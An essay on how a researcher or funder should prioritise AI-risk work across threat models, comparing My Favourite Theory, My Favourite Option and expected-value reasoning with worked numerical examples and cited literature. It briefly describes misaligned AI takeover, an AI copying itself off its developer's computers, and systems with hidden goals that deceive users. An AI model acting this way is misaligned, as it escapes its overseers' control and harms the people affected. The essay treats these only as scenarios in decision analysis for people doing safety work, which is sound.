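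Many researchers group risks by cause. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) groups them by who or what is primarily responsible: humans who use AI to do harm (misuse), AI systems that pursue the wrong goals (misalignment), or interactions within a complex system (systemic risk). A power seizure is misuse on that definition, so misuse leads in the running example with 60 per cent. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a plan from Google DeepMind, also classifies risks by cause and has a category called misuse, but defines it as a user causing harm against the developer's intent. If the heads of an AI company used their own system to seize power, they would not be acting against the developer's intent. If the researcher expects every power seizure to happen that way, misuse keeps only the 25 per cent for misuse attacks, and misalignment leads with 40.

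Grouping theories by speed has its own difficulties, but the split between abrupt, decisive risks and gradual, accumulative ones in Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* matters for policy. Kasirzadeh recommends central control for decisive risks, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, and a network of bodies to monitor accumulative risks, each watching one sector and sharing what it finds. Kate Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, adds that a serious accident might rally support for an AI ban in time to stop a decisive catastrophe. An accumulative catastrophe may give no such warning. Banks that slowly run down their cash reserves, for example, can borrow from one another and look healthy until they reach a tipping point.

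But grouping theories by speed doesn't give the running example a stable leader either. If a misuse attack would be abrupt, accumulative risks lead by 53 per cent to 47 when a power seizure is assumed to be gradual, but decisive risks lead by 82 to 18 when it is assumed to be a sudden coup. Even the assumption about misuse attacks is doubtful. In Kasirzadeh's main scenario, set in 2040, a cyberattack cuts the power on three continents, and markets crash, riots spread and regional conflicts grow into wars. The attack is abrupt, but the world can't recover because years of manipulation, surveillance and unemployment have weakened it.

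Chin suggests describing each risk along seven dimensions, such as whether anyone intends the harm and whether it comes from humans, AI or both, and attaching safeguards to those features. For example, checks on who is buying access to a model would apply to any intentional harm. This helps find safeguards, but it can't identify a leading theory. Six dimensions have two values and one has three, which makes 192 possible combinations, and even the most likely one might have a tiny credence.

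When choosing what to do, it seems best to group threat models by the action they support. Shah and colleagues defined their risk areas partly this way, grouping pathways to harm that similar safeguards could block. But two threat models can support the same decision about one safeguard and different decisions about another. DeepMind's plans against misuse and misalignment both include monitoring and access controls, so the researcher could treat takeover and misuse attack as one group with 65 per cent credence when deciding about those measures. She couldn't do so when deciding about alignment research, because *Misalignment or misuse?* argues that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely.

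She could regroup the threat models for every decision. That would deal with MacAskill's case, since all 98 versions of prioritarianism agree about the choice there. But following the largest group each time means doing whatever is most likely to be right, so she could go round in the circle described above.

### When threat models overlap

All of this assumes that exactly one threat model is true. Shah and colleagues say that their risk areas are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. As an example of overlap, they give a misaligned AI system that recruits a criminal to help it steal a copy of itself. *The AI Risk Spectrum* mentions cascades in which misuse makes misalignment possible.

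Suppose the researcher drops the assumption that the three threat models exclude one another, and says that a catastrophe would involve a takeover with 50 per cent probability, a power seizure with 45 and a misuse attack with 35. These add up to 130. If at least one must happen and all three never happen together, the extra 30 points are her credence that two of them happen together. She can turn this back into a partition by listing the combinations:

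| What happens | Credence |
|---|---|
| Takeover only | 30 per cent |
| Power seizure only | 25 per cent |
| Misuse attack only | 15 per cent |
| Takeover and power seizure | 10 per cent |
| Takeover and misuse attack | 10 per cent |
| Power seizure and misuse attack | 10 per cent |

Dividing the three original numbers by 1.3 so that they add up to 100 would be a mistake. The results, about 38, 35 and 27 per cent, look almost the same as the running example, but in that example 60 per cent of catastrophes involve no takeover, and here only half do. When threat models overlap, two of them could each have more than 50 per cent, so a model with a majority doesn't necessarily have a higher percentage than all its rivals combined.

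When one threat leads to another, the count also depends on whether catastrophes are classified by how they begin or how they end. Suppose 12 of takeover's 40 percentage points in the original example come from cases in which attackers steal an AI system, remove its safeguards and then lose control of it. Takeover leads with 40 per cent if these cases are classified by how they end. If they are classified by how they begin, they count as misuse attacks, which then lead with 37 per cent, ahead of power seizure at 35 and takeover at 28. Under either classification, better security against theft might prevent these catastrophes, as might a way to regain control of the stolen system.

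In a reply to the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, Vredenburgh finds a related problem in how they divide up the ways humanity might survive. They count a technical limit on AI progress as one complete route to safety, because the other dangers would then no longer arise. She objects that this works only for decisive risks. If the danger comes from how widely institutions already rely on AI, it can keep growing after the technology stops improving.

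## Following the most credible theory as a rule for action

No matter how the researcher lists the threat models, one will normally have more credence than the rest. On her original list, it is misaligned takeover, with 40 per cent. She shouldn't plan as if a takeover were an established fact, but she could still adopt a simple policy of doing whatever would be best if the leading threat model were true.

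My Favourite Theory is moral philosophers' name for the rule of acting on the theory you find most credible. They have argued for 30 years about whether to follow it when you aren't sure which moral theory is right. Its main advantage depends on the uncertainty being about morality, so a defence that works for moral theories may not work for theories about AI.

### The rule and the case for it

On Gustafsson's definition, a person may choose an option if and only if some moral theory permits it and she has no greater credence in any other theory. Her credence in that theory doesn't have to exceed 50%.

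Theologians debated a similar rule in the seventeenth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Jansenists held that you must avoid any action with even a small probability of being wrong. Their Jesuit opponents allowed an action if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. When there are only two principles to choose between, this is the same rule as My Favourite Theory. Edward Gracely proposed the modern rule in 1996, Ted Lockhart named it in 2000, and Gustafsson and Torpman wrote the fullest defence in 2014.

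Gustafsson and Torpman's version of the rule includes two repairs, which MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord explain with examples in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). The first deals with ties. Someone evenly split between a pro-choice view and a radical pro-life view could sabotage an abortion clinic on Wednesday and punish himself for it on Thursday, each time following one of his two favourite theories. Gustafsson and Torpman rule this out by barring him from following whichever of the tied theories he violated most recently. Under the second, when the favourite theory permits every option, he follows the next most credible theory. So if two grants would do equally well against takeovers, the researcher would pick the one that does more against power seizures.

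The main argument for the rule is that it never requires anyone to compare amounts of value between moral theories. Total utilitarians want the largest sum of wellbeing, and average utilitarians want the highest average per person. Someone who weighs both theories needs an exchange rate between a unit of total wellbeing and a unit of average wellbeing. At one for one, average utilitarianism counts for almost nothing in most choices, because raising the average of a large population by one unit takes an enormous number of units in total. Any other rate looks arbitrary.

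The rule also gives consistent choices, at least while credences don't change. One theory ranks all the options, so nobody can get a person who follows the rule to pay for a series of trades that ends where it began, unless the theory's own ranking is circular. Many people already do something similar when they call themselves Kantians or utilitarians and try to live accordingly, even though they aren't certain.

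### Doing what is most likely to be right

My Favourite Option is a different rule, although the two are easy to confuse. A person who follows it picks the option most likely to be right, taking into account every theory she gives any credence.

Suppose that restricting access to the most powerful AI systems would help if the danger is a misaligned takeover or a misuse attack, but would do harm if the danger is a power seizure, because fewer people would control the systems. The researcher is then 65 per cent confident that restricting access is right, and under both rules she should support it. If new evidence moves her credence in takeover to 37 per cent and in power seizure to 38 per cent, she should oppose the restrictions under My Favourite Theory. Under My Favourite Option, she should still support them, because she is 62 per cent confident that they are right.

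This stability is the attraction of My Favourite Option. Splitting takeover into sudden and gradual versions doesn't change its recommendation, as long as both versions favour the same policy. But the recommendation can depend on how she lists her options, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Suppose there are two schemes for restricting access, and her 65 per cent splits into 33 points for one and 32 for the other. Leaving access alone, at 35 per cent, is now the option most likely to be best.

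The other objection to it is that it leads to cycles, like the earlier one in which the researcher kept paying to switch projects and ended up where she began. The cycle arises because a different pair of threat models forms the majority in each comparison. Alignment research ranks above limits on who controls AI under the takeover and misuse-attack models, those limits rank above biodefence under the takeover and power-seizure models, and biodefence ranks above alignment research under the power-seizure and misuse-attack models. Majority voting in a committee can produce cycles in the same way.

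The charge of circularity applies when the choices arrive in pairs. If all three projects are available at once, My Favourite Option selects alignment research, with 40 per cent, and there is no circle. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, whose own theory can also rank options inconsistently across different choices, treat whether a person should look ahead and pick the best whole sequence as a separate question. But a funder who reviews two proposals a month may not be able to look ahead, since she doesn't know what will arrive next.

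### When the stakes differ

Both rules use only a theory's verdict and ignore how much is at stake. Gustafsson illustrates the standard objection with a choice between going up and going down, for someone who divides her credence between two moral theories, T1 and T2. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, the choice looks like this:

| Option | Value under T1 (credence 0.6) | Value under T2 (credence 0.4) | Expected value |
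|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 5 | 1 | 3.4 |
| Down | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

Under My Favourite Theory, she should go up, because T1 is the favourite and going up is worth 5 under T1, while going down is worth 4. But going up gains only one unit if T1 is true and loses three if T2 is true. Its expected value is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, against 4 for going down. Going up has the higher expected value only if she is more than 75 per cent confident of T1.

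A defender of the rule can reasonably reply that the calculation assumes a unit of value under T1 is worth the same as a unit under T2, which nothing in either theory supports. If a unit under T2 were worth only a quarter as much, the possible loss from going up would shrink from 3 to 0.75, and going up would have the higher expected value. The same holds for any exchange rate below one half. Someone who thinks all such exchange rates are meaningless can reject the objection entirely, because it depends on one.

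### Gustafsson's argument against his own rule

In 2022 Gustafsson gave up the rule because of an argument that this reply can't rebut. That argument uses the same numbers but adds new information.

You begin with a credence of one half in each theory. You know that a newly published paper contains a strong argument for one of them, but not which one, and you think each equally likely. After reading it, you will have a credence of 0.6 in the theory it supports. If it supports T1, you will face the choice in the table above. If it supports T2, you will face the mirror image, in which going up is worth 1 under T1 and 5 under T2, and going down is still worth 4 under both.

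If you follow your favourite theory, you will go up in either case. Now work out what that plan is worth before you read the paper, on the supposition that T1 is true. You first need the probability that the paper supports T1 if T1 is true:

P(supports T1 | T1) = P(T1 | supports T1) × P(supports T1) / P(T1) = 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.6.

So if T1 is true, you have a 0.6 chance of getting 5 and a 0.4 chance of getting 1, which averages 3.4. If you had planned to go down either way, you would have got 4 for certain. Because the two cases mirror each other, the figures are the same if T2 is true:

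| Plan | Expected value if T1 is true | Expected value if T2 is true |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the favourite (up either way) | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Do the opposite (down either way) | 4.0 | 4.0 |

You can therefore be certain, before reading anything, that your plan has a lower expected value than the alternative under whichever theory is correct. The argument needs no exchange rate between theories because it compares the plans only within each column. Multiplying every value in the T2 column by a quarter, or by a thousand, would still leave the second plan ahead.

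If the paper shifts your credence by ε, following the most credible theory yields 3 + 4ε, which is less than 4 whenever ε is below a quarter. So with these payoffs the rule does worst when the evidence barely separates the theories, which is when people most need a rule.

Because it may seem contrived that the paper's conclusion also determines which choice you face, Gustafsson gives a second case in which a coin toss determines the choice. Going down is worth 6 under both theories. Going up is worth 7 under one and 1 under the other, depending on the toss. A person who follows her favourite theory goes up when going up is worth 7 under that theory, and down otherwise. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, this gives her an average of 5.3 under each theory, compared with 6 for always going down.

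Gustafsson raises two objections to saving the rule through resolute choice, which means making a plan at the start and sticking to it even if it no longer looks best later. A resolute follower would avoid the bad plan of going up in both cases, because at the start T1 recommends going up only if the paper supports T1, and T2 only if it supports T2. But she would have to ignore the moral evidence she gets from the paper, which doesn't seem conscientious. She would also have to let the plan she made at one moment decide what she does at all later ones, and it's hard to see what is special about the moment when she happened to make it.

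The first answer is fair, even though the better plan is also the same whichever theory the paper supports. A person who maximises expected value does consider the evidence, but she goes down both times because a credence of 0.6 isn't high enough to justify the risk.

The same objection applies to My Favourite Option, since going up is 60 per cent likely to be right each time. It also applies to several more elaborate rules. The Borda rule, adapted from a voting method, gives an option a point for every rival it beats under a theory, subtracts a point for every rival that beats it, and weights the points by credence in that theory. Going up scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and going down scores −0.2. Other philosophers rescale each theory's values so that all theories have the same gap between best and worst, or the same variance. With only two options, both methods again favour going up, by 0.6 to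 0.4.

Gustafsson thinks the problem is general. If you refuse to compare values between theories, all you know about the first choice is that the theories disagree and one is slightly more credible, so you follow that one. The same reasoning applies to the mirror-image choice. The Borda rule and the version that equalises the gap between best and worst avoid the problem if they score all the plans available at the start, but then your choice depends on options you can no longer take.

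He ends by endorsing expected value, though without much enthusiasm. Even if your exchange rate between theories is arbitrary, keeping it fixed guarantees that you'll never follow a plan that does worse than another available plan under every theory. For instance, if a unit of value under T2 counts for a quarter of a unit under T1, you would go up if the paper supports T1 and down if it supports T2. This plan yields 4.6 under T1 and 2.8 under T2, which is a poor result under T2 but a gain under T1.

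### From moral theories to threat models

Threat models are mostly factual claims. The forum post *Making decisions under moral uncertainty* uses the probability that nuclear war would cause human extinction as its example of empirical uncertainty, and whether an AI catastrophe would be a takeover is also an empirical question. Expected utility theory, the standard theory for such questions, weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord remark that the way people handle factual uncertainty gives no support to My Favourite Theory.

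A case from the philosopher Frank Jackson shows why. Jill, a doctor, has a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it but not cure it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure it completely and the other will kill him, and she can't tell which is which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy assigns values of 90 to relief, 100 to a cure and −100 to death. Suppose Jill is 60 per cent confident that B is the cure. If she acted on her favourite hypothesis, she would prescribe B, which has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20, while drug A is worth 90. Prescribing B would be justified only if she were more than 95 per cent sure. Drug A is the right choice even though Jill knows it isn't the best drug, and neither My Favourite Theory nor My Favourite Option could ever select it.

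The researcher can be in Jill's position. Suppose one programme would prevent 5 of every 100 takeovers but only 1 of every 100 catastrophes of the other two kinds, and a second programme would prevent 4 of every 100 catastrophes of any kind. The first is better if takeover is the true threat model, so she would choose it if she followed My Favourite Theory. But with 0.40 credence in takeover, she should expect it to prevent 0.40 × 5 + 0.60 × 1 = 2.6 of every 100 catastrophes, against 4 for the second. If the three kinds of catastrophe are about equally bad, the defender can't use the reply about exchange rates, because the benefits are all measured in catastrophes prevented.

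A refined version of the rule leads to the same conclusion. Christian Tarsney's thesis, *Rationality and Moral Risk* (2017), argues that people should combine moral theories as far as their content allows. In the resulting version of My Favourite Theory, which Gustafsson quotes, you group all the theories whose values you can compare, add up the values within each group, and follow the most credible group. If the researcher can compare the outcomes of all her threat models, the models form a single group with all of her credence, and the refined rule requires her to maximise expected value.

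Expected utility theory requires definite probabilities, and hers are probably as shaky as those of the 2020 survey's respondents. But shaky credences are at least as bad for My Favourite Theory, whose recommendation depends on a five-point lead in credence. The second programme, by contrast, has the higher expected utility unless her credence in takeover rises above 75 per cent.

The other complication is fanaticism. *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker 2024) explains that maximising expected value can let possibilities with very low probability dominate a decision, and that maximising expected choiceworthiness, the equivalent for moral theories, has the same problem. A threat model with a one-in-a-million credence could direct the whole budget if someone claimed that enough was at stake. My Favourite Theory avoids this, which counts in its favour, but it does so by ignoring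 every rival, including those with credences of 35 and 25 per cent. Someone worried about fanaticism could instead ignore only the theories with very low credence.

### Comparing extinction with permanent oligarchy

The problem of comparing values returns when catastrophes differ in kind. A takeover might kill everyone, while a power seizure might leave billions alive under rulers they can never remove. A person who cares only about wellbeing may see rule of this kind as a small loss if the rulers are kind, but as worse than extinction if they are cruel. A person who values self-government for its own sake sees a great loss either way.

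These are disagreements between moral views, though, and they don't match the disagreements between threat models. "The catastrophe would be a takeover" isn't a moral theory with its own units of value. A person with a settled moral view can use that view to judge both outcomes, just as a doctor can compare blindness with deafness before knowing which disease the patient has.

She may also need only a rough comparison. Let *b* be how bad a power seizure is relative to a takeover, with *b* = 1 meaning equally bad. Suppose one project would prevent 1 of every 100 takeovers, and another that costs the same would prevent 3 of every 100 power seizures. The first is worth 0.40 × 1 = 0.40 and the second is worth 0.35 × 3 × *b* = 1.05*b*, so the second is better whenever *b* is above about 0.38. She doesn't have to decide whether permanent oligarchy is 60 or 90 per cent as bad as extinction, because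 the second project is better in both cases.

Under My Favourite Theory, she chooses the first project whatever *b* is. In this choice she acts just like someone who has made the difficult moral comparison and put *b* below 0.38, even though the rule seems to avoid that comparison.

The hard case is a researcher who is unsure which moral view is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several ways of comparing such views, of which the "common ground" approach seems the most useful here. In its example, a person who is certain that welfare has value but unsure whether beauty does can treat a unit of welfare as worth the same on both views and measure everything else against it. The researcher can do the same with self-government in place of beauty. Suppose she gives equal credence to a view on which *b* is 0.2 and one on which it is 0.8. If both views value lost welfare equally,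 and so agree on how bad a takeover would be, her expected *b* is 0.5, and the second project is the better choice.

The approach fails when the views have no unit in common. Someone may hold that subjecting people to permanent rule without their consent is absolutely wrong, and refuse to say how many lives would outweigh it. Another proposal places every moral theory on one universal scale. Gustafsson objects that this only moves the arbitrariness to the credences, because two versions of utilitarianism could agree about every choice but assign values of different sizes, and no argument could show which deserves more credence.

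So the original motive for My Favourite Theory still holds for a researcher who is torn between moral views of this kind. But Gustafsson's later argument applies to her too, since it doesn't depend on comparing theories.

Sometimes a decision-maker can't tell whether her uncertainty is empirical or moral. She may be unsure whether gradual disempowerment would be a catastrophe, either because she doesn't know how powerless people would become or because she doesn't know how much that matters if they're content. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord discuss a woman who is unsure whether chickens are persons and can't tell whether her doubt is about biology or ethics. They think it would be bizarre if she had to find out which before deciding whether to eat one, and they take this as a reason to handle both kinds of uncertainty the same way.

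### Practical reasons for following one theory

A rule can be wrong about what makes a choice right and still be a good way of making choices. Philosophers distinguish a criterion of right, which determines what a person ought to do, from a decision procedure, which she uses to work it out. A defender of My Favourite Theory could give it up as a criterion of right and keep it as a decision procedure.

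The obvious reason to follow the most credible theory is to save time, since estimating how every grant would perform under every threat model is slow. For a travel grant of a few hundred dollars, a day spent on estimates could easily be worth more than the resulting improvement in the decision. Estimates are more worthwhile for a yearly budget or a choice of career. In the example of the two programmes, following the most credible theory gives up more than a third of the benefit, and six rough numbers and a minute of arithmetic are enough to show this. The shortcut is also least reliable when the stakes differ most between threat models, so even a hurried funder should ask whether the theory's recommendation would be disastrous if the theory were false.

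Focus is another reason given for the rule, but it supports choosing one problem and staying with it. A researcher becomes good at alignment or biosecurity by working on it for years, and she'll achieve little if she reconsiders her choice every month. My Favourite Theory requires her to switch as soon as a rival overtakes the leader, and in the running example a shift of three points of credence from takeover to power seizure is enough. If she wants to stay focused, she should give weight to the skills she already has, which the rule leaves out unless her favourite theory happens to recommend doing so.

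The argument from accountability seems stronger. If a foundation announces that it considers takeover the likeliest catastrophe and will fund accordingly, donors can easily see whether its grants match. An expected-value calculation contains many more numbers, and staff who already know which grant they want can adjust them until that grant ranks first. But a foundation can also change which threat model leads by redrawing its list of models. Donors could check more if the foundation published its list, its credences and its estimates of what each grant would prevent before choosing which grants to fund.

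## Weighing every threat model by its stakes and by what can be done about it

If the researcher stops following the leading threat model, she has to ask what each project would achieve under all of them. She needs three numbers for each threat model: how likely it is, how bad the catastrophe would be, and how much of the danger the project would remove. She multiplies the three together and adds up the results:

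value of a project = Σ (credence × severity × fraction of the risk removed),

where Σ means "add up over all the threat models". Severity is how much worse the world would be with the catastrophe than without it. The fraction removed measures tractability, or how much a given amount of money or work can do about the threat. It includes only what the project adds, so a project gets no credit for preventing something that governments would have prevented anyway.

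Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, illustrates the general rule with a lottery winner who wants to give money away. The winner has 60 per cent credence that family comes first, and 40 per cent credence in a utilitarian view that strongly favours a malaria charity. On the family view, giving to relatives is worth 60 and giving to the charity is worth 40. On the utilitarian view, the figures are 10 and 1,000. The expected value of giving to relatives is 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 10 = 40, and the expected value of giving to the charity is 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 1,000 = 424. Giving to the charity has more than ten times the expected value, even though the winner thinks the family view is more likely to be correct.

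A danger can therefore justify action when its probability is well below 50 per cent. In another of Makins's examples, people wear seat belts without expecting to crash. But a threat model with 90 per cent credence adds nothing to a project's value if the project can't do anything about that threat. Ranking projects by credence alone would make sense only if every catastrophe were equally bad and every project removed the same fraction of the risk it targeted.

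### The running example

Suppose that the three catastrophes are equally bad, so each has a severity of 1. Suppose also that ten million dollars would remove 1 per cent of the takeover risk, 2 per cent of the power-seizure risk or 4 per cent of the misuse risk, depending on which project gets the money. A shared project that costs the same would remove 1.5 per cent of all three. (These numbers are invented too.)

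| Project | Credence in the threats it affects | Fraction of that risk removed | Value in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover project | 0.40 | 1 per cent | 0.40 |
| Power-seizure project | 0.35 | 2 per cent | 0.70 |
| Misuse project | 0.25 | 4 per cent | 1.00 |
| Shared project | 1.00 | 1.5 per cent | 1.50 |

The values are percentage points of the conditional risk, so the takeover project would prevent 0.40 of every 100 AI catastrophes. Multiplying the values by the overall chance of an AI catastrophe doesn't change their order, but it matters if she is also considering projects unrelated to AI.

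The project aimed at takeover, the leading threat model, ranks last. It would still rank below the misuse project if takeover had a modest majority of her credence. If the other two threat models keep their present ratio of 35 to 25, her credence in takeover has to exceed 62.5 per cent before the takeover project ranks above both of the other specialised projects.

### Where the tractability figures come from

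The result depends heavily on the fractions in the table, which are hard to estimate. The number of people already working on a problem is a rough clue, because if there are few, the easiest work may still be available. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says that probably around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, and that many other risks each have tens of people working on them. The organisation's *Extreme power concentration* mentions a few dozen people who work on AI-enabled concentration of power, not all of them full time.

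Ten million dollars might therefore do more against power seizures than against takeovers, though 80,000 Hours also warns that so few people have tried anything that nobody yet knows what works. A neglected problem may offer many easy opportunities or none. The figures apply only to the next ten million dollars, since returns usually change as spending grows.

Tractability also depends on who is acting. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, a research note by Mia Taylor and William MacAskill, compares futures in which AI fully automates AI research in 2027, 2035 or 2045. It separates how likely each date is from how much a person could achieve if that date were correct. They tentatively conclude that well-informed researchers who can start immediately should focus on 2027 when working against AI takeover, while funders should focus on dates closer to 2035, because it would be difficult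 to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in a hurry. A researcher and a funder with the same credences could therefore reasonably choose different projects.

### Projects that help under several threat models

Jill, the doctor, was right to choose drug A even though she knew it wasn't the best drug. Kaczmarek and Lloyd retell a similar case about 100 trapped miners in *Moral Uncertainty, Pure Justifiers, and Agent-Centred Options*. Blocking one of two shafts saves 50 miners on average, while doing nothing saves 90.

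Shared projects can win in the same way. Suppose each specialised project removed 3 per cent of its own risk. Their values would be 1.20, 1.05 and 0.75 points, and the shared project would beat them all with 1.50, although it is only half as effective as the right specialised project against any one threat. With equal severities, a shared project beats a specialised one whenever

fraction removed by the shared project > credence in the specialised project's threat × fraction it removes.

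If the leading threat model has 40 per cent, a shared project needs to be only slightly more than 40 per cent as effective as the project aimed at that threat. The less credence the leader has, the lower this bar gets. (With the table's original numbers, even someone who follows My Favourite Theory would choose the shared project, because it removes more of the takeover risk than the takeover project does.)

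Projects that help with more than one threat model are harder to find in practice than in invented examples. *Extreme power concentration* covers both deliberate power grabs and gradual disempowerment, but according to *New 80k problem profile*, the note announcing it, people often work on interventions that help with only one route to power concentration.

Securing model weights would plausibly help against more than one threat. The weights are the learned numbers that make an AI system work, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the system. Good security would stop criminals from stealing a model and removing its safeguards. It could also make it harder for a misaligned system to copy itself to computers its developer doesn't control. But it would do much less against a power seizure by the developer's own leaders, who already have access to the weights.

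Requiring developers to report serious failures to an outside body would leave a similar gap. Other companies could learn early about systems that deceive their users and about criminals who get past safeguards, but the requirement would help against a power seizure only if employees could report their own bosses. Independent evaluators could cover all three threats if developers let them test for hidden goals, skill at designing weapons, and secret instructions to obey a particular person.

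These arguments are based on how the measures would work, and they don't establish how much risk each would remove. The overlap between Google DeepMind's plans against misuse and misalignment gives them some support, but not for the threat of a developer seizing power, which DeepMind's definition of misuse leaves out.

The gap can change the ranking. If the shared project removed 1.5 per cent of the takeover and misuse risks but none of the power-seizure risk, it would be worth 0.65 × 1.5 = 0.975 points, just behind the misuse project. So the researcher should check a project against each threat model separately before she calls it shared.

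### Small credences and enormous stakes

The lottery winner's choice shows how easily fanaticism can arise. The charity stays ahead until credence in the utilitarian view falls below about 2 per cent. If that view valued the donation at a million instead of 1,000, a credence of about one in 50,000 would be enough. Makins calls this swamping, and describes it as the other side of the rule's sensitivity to stakes. You can't have a rule that takes unlikely disasters seriously and never lets one of them dominate, unless you put some limit on the stakes. (Infinite stakes cause a separate problem, because an option that might be infinitely good or infinitely bad has no defined expected value at all.)

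Suppose the researcher gives a fourth catastrophe a credence of one in a million, and a project would remove 1 per cent of that risk. The catastrophe would have to be 1.5 million times as bad as a takeover for this project to match the shared project's 1.50 points.

She can avoid this by setting a ceiling on severity. If she thinks nothing is worse than the three catastrophes on her list, then eliminating a one-in-a-million risk is worth at most 0.0001 points. Makins mentions such limits as a possible remedy but notes that they raise disputes of their own. Near the ceiling, for example, she would have to treat the loss of a thousand civilisations as hardly worse than the loss of one.

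Makins prefers that people ask how much they would want an option if a given theory were true, instead of using the values the theory itself assigns. This helps people who are unsure about morality, because a theory can no longer dominate just by assigning huge values. It changes little for the researcher, who already sets severities by what she cares about. If she cares a million times more about one outcome than another, that outcome can still dominate her decision.

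In practice, tractability helps limit the weight the formula gives to improbable threats with enormous stakes. When the evidence for a threat is so thin that its credence is one in a million, there is rarely good evidence that a particular project would reduce the risk rather than increase it. This protection is incomplete, since someone could always claim larger stakes, but it would be a mistake to reject the formula for ordinary decisions because of such cases.

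### Comparing unlike catastrophes

Assuming that all the catastrophes are equally severe makes the misuse project look better than it should. A biological attack might kill a tenth of humanity and leave the rest to rebuild, while a takeover might kill everyone or leave them permanently powerless. If a takeover were more than 2.5 times as bad as a misuse attack and more than 1.75 times as bad as a power seizure, the takeover project would move from last to first among the specialised projects. Many people would accept those ratios. The shared project would still rank above the takeover project, however bad a takeover was.

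She often needs to know only whether a ratio is above some threshold, as with the comparison between extinction and permanent oligarchy. Taylor and MacAskill avoid most of the difficulty by assuming that nearly all of the future's expected value lies in a near-best outcome, and that extreme concentration of power, a major war or a bioweapon disaster would each make such an outcome very unlikely. All these catastrophes then count as almost total losses, so they are treated as equally severe. They admit that their simplifying assumptions are too strong. Someone who thinks that billions of people could live well under a permanent but mild dictatorship will reject this one.

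Their method shows something the running example doesn't, which is that the value of preventing a takeover depends on what happens afterwards. Taylor estimates that if AI research is automated in 2027 and there is no takeover, there is a 76 per cent chance of avoiding extreme concentration of power, then a 97 per cent chance of avoiding other catastrophes, then a 57 per cent chance that people with good enough values are in charge, and then a 50 per cent chance that they don't go wrong when working out or combining those values. These multiply to 0.21, so on these figures preventing a takeover saves only about a fifth of what a near-best future would be worth. Work against power seizures would make work against takeovers more valuable, because the people saved from a takeover would be less likely to end up under a dictator.

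### Whether guesses are good enough

Taylor calls several of her estimates "illegible guesses", and MacAskill's overall figure for 2027 is 0.044, about a fifth of hers. The estimates can still help someone choose between dates, because that choice depends on the ratio between the dates' values, and the two ratios are much closer. Taylor thinks the future after an avoided takeover is worth 1.29 times as much if automation comes in 2035 as if it comes in 2027, and MacAskill thinks it is worth 1.54 times as much. On Taylor's figures, a person should focus on 2027 if they could reduce takeover risk by at least 29 per cent more in that scenario than in the 2035 one. On MacAskill's figures, the threshold is 54 per cent. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be between strangers, since they wrote the note together.

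The researcher can test her guesses by asking how wrong they would have to be to change her choice. She guessed that the misuse project would remove 4 per cent of the misuse risk. If it removes less than 2.8 per cent, it drops behind the power-seizure project, and if it removes less than 1.6 per cent, it also drops behind the takeover project. Estimates like these could easily be wrong by more than that, especially if they come from the people asking for the money, so she shouldn't put much trust in the order of the three specialised projects.

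The shared project removes 1.5 per cent of every risk, so if the severities are equal, it is worth 1.50 points whatever her credences are. That is useful to someone who doesn't trust her credences as single numbers. But the project's lead depends on the 1.5 per cent estimate, and disappears if the true figure is 1 per cent or less.

Even a funder who refuses to guess and just follows the leading threat model is assuming that money spent on that threat does at least as much good as money spent elsewhere.

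### Planning for the worlds where work can help

If nothing the researcher does could make a difference in some future, every project removes none of the risk there, so that future doesn't affect which project is best. But this doesn't show that she isn't in such a future.

Suppose her 40 points of credence in takeover consist of 30 in which the problem is too hard for anyone to solve in time and 10 in which the takeover project would remove 4 per cent of the risk. The project is worth 0.10 × 4 = 0.40 points, as before. She can reasonably design it around the 10 points where it might help. But if she forgets the other 30 and credits the project with removing 4 per cent of the whole takeover risk, she gets 0.40 × 4 = 1.60 points, and the project moves from last place to first, ahead of the shared project.

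In April 2022, members of the forum LessWrong argued about this temptation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had written that humanity was very likely doomed because alignment is extremely hard and nobody had a workable plan. He suggested that people aim to "die with dignity", meaning that they should improve the odds of survival as much as they could while staying honest about how bad they were. He worried that people would escape an unpleasant conclusion by assuming something convenient.

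Jeffrey Ladish's reply, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, borrowed a strategy from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is losing badly works out which cards could still save her, called her outs, and plays as if she will draw one, because playing safe would only make her lose more slowly. Ladish thought people working on AI risk should do the same, and should look for outs if they had none. He considered this the same strategy as Yudkowsky's, under a name less likely to make people give up.

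Ladish agreed that nobody should plan around "comfortable improbabilities", but he distinguished them from things that have to work if humanity is to survive. A successful plan will probably need several things to go right, so it makes sense to work on one of them even if the others look unlikely. This seems right, provided that the researcher multiplies the value of her work by the probability that the others go right. If her work matters only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one half, it matters in one case out of eight. Each further condition lowers the probability again, which is why you can make a convenient assumption about once before it becomes a bad idea, as one commenter recalled Yudkowsky saying.

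Several commenters thought the card game was a poor model. A Magic player knows what is in her deck, but nobody knows all the ways an AI catastrophe might be avoided. One pointed out that if things might turn out better than you expect, a desperate gamble will usually do worse than ordinary good play. Another imagined a hundred people each playing to different outs and getting in one another's way.

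Ladish answered that too few people were trying to come up with good plans. He said a leading alignment researcher had told him about being demotivated by Yudkowsky's constant predictions of failure. That is a real harm, but it's one anecdote, and it is a better argument for encouraging people than for any particular way of estimating their chances.

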